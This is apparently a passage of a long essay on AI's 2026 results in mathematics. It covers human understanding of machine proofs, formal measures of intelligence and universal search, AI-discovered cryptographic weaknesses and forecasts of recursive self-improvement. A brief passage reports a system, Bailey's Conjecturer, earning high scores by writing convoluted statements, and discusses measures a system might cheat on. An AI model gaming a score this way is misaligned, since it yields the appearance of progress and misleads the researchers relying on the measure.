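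A theorem can be useful even if nobody understands its proof, so "empty triumph" goes too far. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. The test no longer needs that assumption, and engineers can use it without knowing why. But De Toffoli and Duede do show that mathematicians want more from a proof than to know whether the theorem is true.

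Understanding has practical uses too. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, UCLA computer scientist Amit Sahai imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power station on principles no person has thought of. The system might prove that the design is safe, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the station. People would still have to judge whether the model correctly describes the real materials and what happens to the stored energy when the station shuts down. Sahai therefore wants many research groups to spend months at a time studying AI's ideas, with AI's help.

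Sahai argues that AI won't reduce the number of mathematicians needed, even if it makes each one more productive, because people need time to understand anything deeply and no tool removes this limit. If he is right, then even if AI could produce good theorems without end, people would only have time to understand and benefit from some of them.

### Sixty thousand pages and 940

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of a proof that is hard to read. Alpöge first said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day. The only complete proof was the Lean code, and Alpöge was still absorbing parts of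 the argument.

A much shorter proof appeared on the same day, in a 940-page draft that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo had worked on for about twelve years without AI. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, had hoped to bring him to Stanford for a year to polish it. After Alpöge's announcement, Vakil released the draft at once in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) and asked people to check it. He wrote that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and that it looked good so far.

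The draft is not yet a proof. Within about eight hours, mathematicians using AI models had reported problems. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reports that an important calculation may be wrong and another step does not follow. The part that should derive the final result contains only placeholder text. Masullo said he had known of many errors and had expected to spend another year on revisions. As of 25 November, Conrad described the draft as undergoing major revision.

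羅 (2026) reports in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* that the mathematical physicist John Baez thought Masullo's approach worth understanding even if it fails. Baez also noticed that some AI agents assigned to repair the draft switched partway through to Alpöge and Claude's proof. That is a sensible shortcut for somebody who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't help determine whether Masullo's approach can work.

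The comparison does not show that people write short proofs and AI writes long ones. Masullo's draft is incomplete, and its missing parts could be long. Alpöge also admitted that he had not tried to keep his version short.

### Can people recover the ideas later?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs together in the same way.

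The quasi-Riemann proof supports him. OpenAI released it on 6 October, and by 19 October Radziwiłł, Dunn and other number theorists had unpacked much of it and begun to work out its implications. They had an advantage because the proof used methods they had helped to develop. Quanta Magazine contrasted it with other recent AI proofs that no expert had unpacked, and Landymore describes OpenAI's proofs in general as impractically long and very hard to understand. Experts had a strong reason to study this proof, so their success doesn't show that anyone will do the same for hundreds of less famous ones.

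Alpöge expected his proof to become far simpler, "likely immediately". By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the Lean code from about 17 million lines to 76,000. They also made an edition for human readers, which is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines, so shortening a proof is a different task from explaining it.

AI has helped with explanation as well. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three sentences. In outline, the proof first shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit throughout some stretches of numbers, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. This limit rules out zeros to the right of the critical line, and symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. Almost all the difficulty is in establishing the limit,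 which uses the chains of theta lifts.

Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein and three AI systems wrote a 265-page guide to the proof. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, but it is still incomplete because it proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for parts of the argument. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

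On this evidence, AI makes opaque proofs easier to study, but in November it was much better at checking and shortening them than at explaining them. That could change quickly. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, was already using AI to summarise recent mathematics and prove new theorems. The popular mathematics writer Grant Sanderson wants to encourage people to do more to explain mathematics, and in *If math is more than proof* (2026) he proposes that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems.

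### Who decides what is worth proving?

Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' declaration but did not sign it, because it seemed to him to make understanding the one correct goal. He places mathematicians on a spectrum, from those who solve problems mainly to gain understanding to those who seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He thinks the declaration might seem to imply that temperaments like his are wrong. If he is right, AI's successes affect mathematicians differently. When AI proves a theorem without explaining it, someone who wants to understand the theorem still has plenty to do, but someone who wanted to be the one to prove it has lost the chance.

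Gowers found that his views overlapped considerably with those of the mathematician Daniel Litt. Both had published essays on AI and mathematics in August. Bruce Schneier and Kasra Rafi cited the two essays in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which argued that gloom about the profession was premature. They wrote that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. In their view, AI was good at finding counterexamples and combining known ideas but had not built a substantial new theory.

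The results of October and November made Schneier and Rafi's comparison with mathematicians out of date. Their point about new theory has held up better, since experts found no new concepts in the quasi-Riemann proof, but they expected AI to overcome this limitation, probably "sooner rather than later". An argument for human mathematicians that depends on what AI cannot yet do may not last long. The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, made such an argument in October when it said that human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions and supplying key ideas (quoted in Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*).

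In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people have a role in mathematics that does not depend on any weakness in AI. He grants that a machine may become better than people at proposing questions, but says it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value that people give them. Mathematicians could once avoid discussing this, because a hard proof was usually enough to show that work mattered. Now that proofs are easy to produce, he argues, they have to decide openly what they want to reward, and should not be embarrassed about valuing a result less once it becomes easy to obtain.

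Braverman is right that no theorem or machine can settle what people should care about. With this argument he establishes who has the authority to choose, but says little about whether good choices will last. If people decided to value calculations like 845 × 109, or the ten-thousandth table leg, the supply of valued things would be endless, but that would not reassure anyone. In practice, mathematicians do not choose freely what to value. They can decide to care about invariants, but not whether invariants will help classify geometric objects, as Mumford found they do.

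### Would a stronger reasoner lose interest?

Suppose a reasoner understands far more mathematics than any person. Many theorems that people consider deep would be as obvious to it as 1,001² = 1,002,001 is to someone who knows the identity. Similarly, the superintelligent alien in Hughes and colleagues' example finds nothing new in a series of aircraft designs. If there were no mathematics beyond what we have now, such a reasoner would run out of interesting theorems sooner than we would.

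Poincaré's account of elegance could make this worse. He thought mathematicians enjoy an elegant result partly because it lets a limited mind take in many facts at once. A reasoner with a vast memory could hold all those facts separately and might have less use for the elegant result. But even a vast memory can hold only finitely many theorems, while the identity about squares covers infinitely many. So general laws would still be useful to the reasoner, though it might care only about laws much broader than the ones we care about.

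Greater understanding also produces new questions. Lagrange could not have asked whether VP and VNP are different, because nobody had defined an algebraic circuit. Claude's proof that they are different left a sharper question about the permanent. Progress does not always work this way. The proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 settled the main question, although people may still ask why it is 9/4.

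Turing's halting theorem ensures that no program will ever run out of questions, but the remaining ones could be as patternless as the digits of Ω. To stay interested, a reasoner needs questions that it can't answer yet but could learn to answer, and whose answers would explain something else. People have kept finding such questions for more than two thousand years. Because they all had minds of roughly similar ability, we can be confident that human mathematicians will keep finding them, but much less confident that a far more capable reasoner would.

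Such a reasoner's interests might also stop matching ours. It could keep finding theorems it has good reason to value but whose explanations are too long for a person to read in a lifetime. Mathematics would still interest the reasoner, but people could do little with its newest results except apply them.

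## Does endless mathematics mean intelligence has no upper limit?

Even if mathematics never runs out, a reasoner might reach a point where it could hardly become more intelligent. Whether such a point exists depends on how one measures intelligence. A well-known 2007 definition has a maximum score that no amount of mathematics can raise, but one can just as easily define a measure with no maximum.

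### A score that never exceeds 1

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared many psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one lands heads half the time, so the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, and no agent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than half the rounds.

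Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so a game that goes on forever has to pay less and less per round. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The intelligence of π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a program can calculate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves it. As with the programs in the definition of Ω, no description is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. V is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

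An endless supply of theorems does not change this. Suppose an environment asks for one proof after another and gives a reward of 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. An agent that finds the first twenty proofs and then gets stuck receives a total reward of more than 0.999999, and proving the infinitely many remaining theorems would add less than a millionth.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, weights them by simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K. But a finite table of AIXI's choices could score as close to the maximum as one likes if it covered enough steps, because the longer the table, the less the remaining rewards add up to. Nobody could compute such a table in practice.

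The score also depends on the programming language used for K. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as one of a family of weighted measures and describes the choice of language as "highly nontrivial". A language with very short commands for setting proof problems would give mathematics far more weight, but the total still could not exceed 1.

### Measuring reach

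One could instead measure a reasoner by the hardest problem it can solve. For example, its reach could be the largest n for which it can correctly work out whether each n-state Turing machine halts. A program that never makes a mistake must have a finite reach, because otherwise it would solve the halting problem. Another program can always reach at least one state further, so no program has the greatest reach.

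Another version ranks reasoners by the strongest theory whose consequences they can use. This ranking has no maximum either, since adding the statement that a theory is consistent gives a stronger theory.

Both versions count things as intelligence that hardly seem like it. A program can answer more questions by using a stored table of answers, and anyone can write down another axiom, even one that contradicts the rest.

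Whether a measure has a ceiling also depends partly on the scale used. If we replace a reach of n with the score 1 − 1/2^n, reaches of 1, 2 and 10 become 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.999. The ranking is the same, but the score now has a ceiling of 1. So a ceiling doesn't prove that improvement must stop, or that the last improvements are unimportant. They are unimportant on Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives almost no weight to any environment with a long description. Somebody who cares a great deal about one such environment has no reason to accept those weights.

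### Learning from less

François Chollet thought that measuring skill was a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can "buy" any amount of skill at a task by building in knowledge about it or by giving a system unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

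Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond what the system's practice and starting knowledge prepared it for. Priors are the part of the solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while practising. If two systems with no useful priors become equally good at the same task, but one needed ten times as much experience, that one scores a tenth as high. The full formula averages over many tasks and gives more weight to the ones people value.

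Chollet rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for every possible intelligence, and thought a useful measure had to be tied to tasks that matter to humans. His own tests are puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to pass by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for that type of puzzle.

Efficiency of this kind can have a hard limit. Suppose a player has to find a whole number from 1 to a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on can take 999,999 questions. Asking each time whether the number is in the lower half of those remaining takes at most 20. No strategy can guarantee success in 19, because 19 answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. A player who has discovered halving cannot improve on that guarantee, however intelligent they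 become.

In a more recent post, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes very little difference. The blogger Alex Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He agreed that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thought the post was mostly wrong.

We can learn little about mathematics from a limit like this. The player in the guessing game lacks information, while a mathematician who has read the axioms of ZF has all the information needed to derive every theorem of ZF but lacks the time to work them out. Chollet's formula doesn't count computing time, so a system could learn from data as efficiently as possible and still take a trillion years to find a proof.

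### If every reasoner had forever

The best argument for an upper limit starts from the fact that a program can list every theorem of ZF without mathematical insight. It will eventually print everything that Claude or any mathematician could prove from those axioms. Two reasoners with unlimited time and paper can therefore reach exactly the same theorems, and the more intelligent one only reaches them sooner.

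This is true, but it is an odd reason to call them equally intelligent. Legg and Hutter remarked that solving a problem in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all", since trying a vast number of possible solutions might be enough. They concluded that intelligence has to do with adapting and learning quickly. The reasoners differ in that ability, and unlimited time makes them equal by removing the need for it. Even then, they are equal only within ZF, and neither can use the list to decide which new axioms to trust.

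A more serious version of the argument takes speed into account. Leonid Levin published a universal search method in 1973 (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). It works for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factorising a number, which can be checked by multiplying the factors, or finding a proof, which can be checked with a proof checker.

Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple schedule in which the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, giving the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Levin's method instead gives a program of l bits 1/2^l of the time. If that program would find and check an answer in t steps, Levin's method finds one in at most 2^l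 × t steps.

The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the problem, so it is the same for a ten-digit number as for a million-digit one. Theorists often ignore fixed factors when they compare methods. By that standard, a search program a few lines long is as good as the best possible reasoner on every problem of this kind.

Hutter extended the idea to problems whose answers are not easy to check. His program starts with any correct method for a task, however slow, and divides its time between three jobs:

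1. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the slow method, and does so within a stated time limit.
2. It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the input it has received.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If that program doesn't finish, Hutter's program chooses again and allows twice as many steps.

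Suppose a program p is provably correct and provably takes at most t(x) steps on input x. Hutter proved that his program then takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d depend on p but not on x. Calculating the time limit is usually quick, so for large enough inputs Hutter's program is at worst about five times slower than the best method that anyone could ever prove correct.

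Hutter's own example was multiplying two n-by-n matrices. In 2002 nobody knew whether some method needed only about n² log n steps. OpenAI's results of October and November 2026 show that none does, and that the best possible growth rate is about n^(9/4). Hutter's program had already achieved this rate in 2002, provided that the new method has a formal proof of correctness. On large enough matrices, the program would find the method and the proof by itself. On this view, matrix multiplication has had no room for improvement since 2002, although nobody knew the best method until 2026.

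### What the constants hide

Nobody uses Hutter's program to multiply matrices, and Hutter admitted that his bounds on c and d are "tremendous". If the proof that a method is correct and fast has L bits, c is 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by roughly L². For a proof of only 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters or less than a page, c is about 10^3,020 steps, even ignoring a further unspecified factor.

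The school method takes about n³ steps, so searching for a faster method would not save time until the matrices had about 10^1,007 rows. Lloyd estimates that the universe can store only 10^90 bits. On any matrix that could be stored, Hutter's program therefore does little more than run the school method, at as little as a fifth of its normal speed.

Levin's search has the same difficulty. Suppose the best program for a problem needs a billion steps, and a computer performs 10^18 steps a second. The program itself would finish in a billionth of a second. Levin's bound for the search depends on how long the program is:

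| Length of the best program | Levin's bound for the search |
|---|---|
| 30 bits | about 1 second |
| 60 bits | about 37 years |
| 100 bits | about 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^284 years |

A thousand bits is 125 characters, or about two lines of text. Any program that could reasonably be called a mathematician would be far longer.

The argument for a limit also depends on treating many different factors as if they were one. Levin's theorem limits how far each particular reasoner can be ahead of his search, but each extra bit in the reasoner's program doubles that limit. Programs can be arbitrarily long, so the theorem sets no limit for reasoners in general. The shortened Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 76,000 lines, gives some idea of the leads that occur in practice. If each line had required a choice between only two possibilities, there would have been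 about 10^22,878 combinations to try, and Alpöge and Claude found a proof without trying them.

Manuel Blum showed that for some problems, there is always a faster program than any given one that solves them. Hutter's theorem avoids this by considering only provably correct programs. Blum constructed his problems for the purpose, and a reasoner could not simply work through the series of ever faster programs, because no program can generate it. Still, the result shows that no reasoner can be perfect in the sense of being as fast as possible at everything.

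### From theorems to codes

If mathematics leaves so much room for better reasoners, it matters whether mathematical skill is useful elsewhere. On 9 October, three days after OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was "not aware of any direct practical implications" of them. The new method for the Fourier transform replaced the factor log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999 (the number of nines is approximate). With that exponent, the method saves about one step in three trillion for a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

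Aaronson still had no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical value once mathematicians understood them. He saw this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people were content to let AI models apply the ideas as well.

Cryptography was a likely place for practical effects to appear first, because it relies on some mathematical problems being hard. A simple code could depend on the fact that multiplying 53 by 59 is easier than finding the factors of 3,127. Real systems use much larger numbers or different problems. For most of them, nobody has proved that the code can't be broken quickly. Engineers trust them because many people have tried to break them and failed. On 25 November, Aaronson predicted that some of AI's new algorithms would break codes in use, and said he was virtually certain that the companies already had at least one major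 result of this kind.

Ten days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had independently discovered that some cryptographic methods used online are weaker than people believed. Both made their discoveries while testing models they had not yet released. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

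This is a clear case of mathematics having large practical consequences. Systems that people had considered safe turned out to be unsafe because someone worked out a little more of what follows from the rules. The rules had not changed, and nobody had damaged any equipment. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much new mathematics was involved.

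Codebreaking is weaker evidence that mathematical skill transfers to other kinds of work, because breaking a code is a mathematical problem. A computer can also usually check at once whether an attack has succeeded. In that respect, codebreaking is much more like finding a proof than running a school or treating a patient.

### Work without a proof checker

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the skill will carry over to at least one other field, AI research. Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Once that happens, Patel expects progress to speed up so much that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was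 an important reason for the change.

The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Patel argues that this weakness matters in mathematics because most conjectures are meant to lead people to new theories. Companies that develop AI care much less about theory and mainly want to know which methods improve their models, so solving one well-defined problem after another should be worth more to them than to mathematicians.

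Patel's example is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available. AI's successes in mathematics often came from connecting existing ideas in this way. AI research also provides some direct evidence. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of this acceleration.

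The obvious objection is that most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers readers including Cindy Wu, who applied this objection to AI research too. Somebody has to define a score before a system can improve it, and Wu thinks most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot cheat on.

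Patel answered that AI research has plenty of suitable measures. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements on one measure often help elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it later proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models are now useful in many other areas.

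These examples are good evidence that methods spread from one field to another, but they don't fully answer Wu. An exact measure can still reward the wrong thing. Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer, for example, earned high scores by writing convoluted statements. Tests in AI research can also be slow, because researchers have to train a model with a new design to find out whether it predicts text better. And some achievements have no quick test, such as the conceptual breakthroughs Patel and Grant Sanderson discussed, which can take a century to verify, as Lagrange's work on rearranging solutions did before it grew into group theory.

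Chollet's distinction gives another reason for caution. AlphaProof became very skilled by practising on millions of statements, but this does not show that it could learn a trade from a few dozen examples, as a human apprentice might. Such a system could keep improving at mathematics without getting much better at work where there are few chances to practise and mistakes have serious consequences.

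AI's abilities in late 2026 were uneven. Patel conceded that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not do a video editor's work, and that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. In September, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the technological singularity had already begun but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, though he still unloaded his dishwasher himself.

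Forecasters who have seen the same mathematical results disagree about how long this will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Ege Erdil gave a probability of about 20% that AI would improve rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, although he expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.
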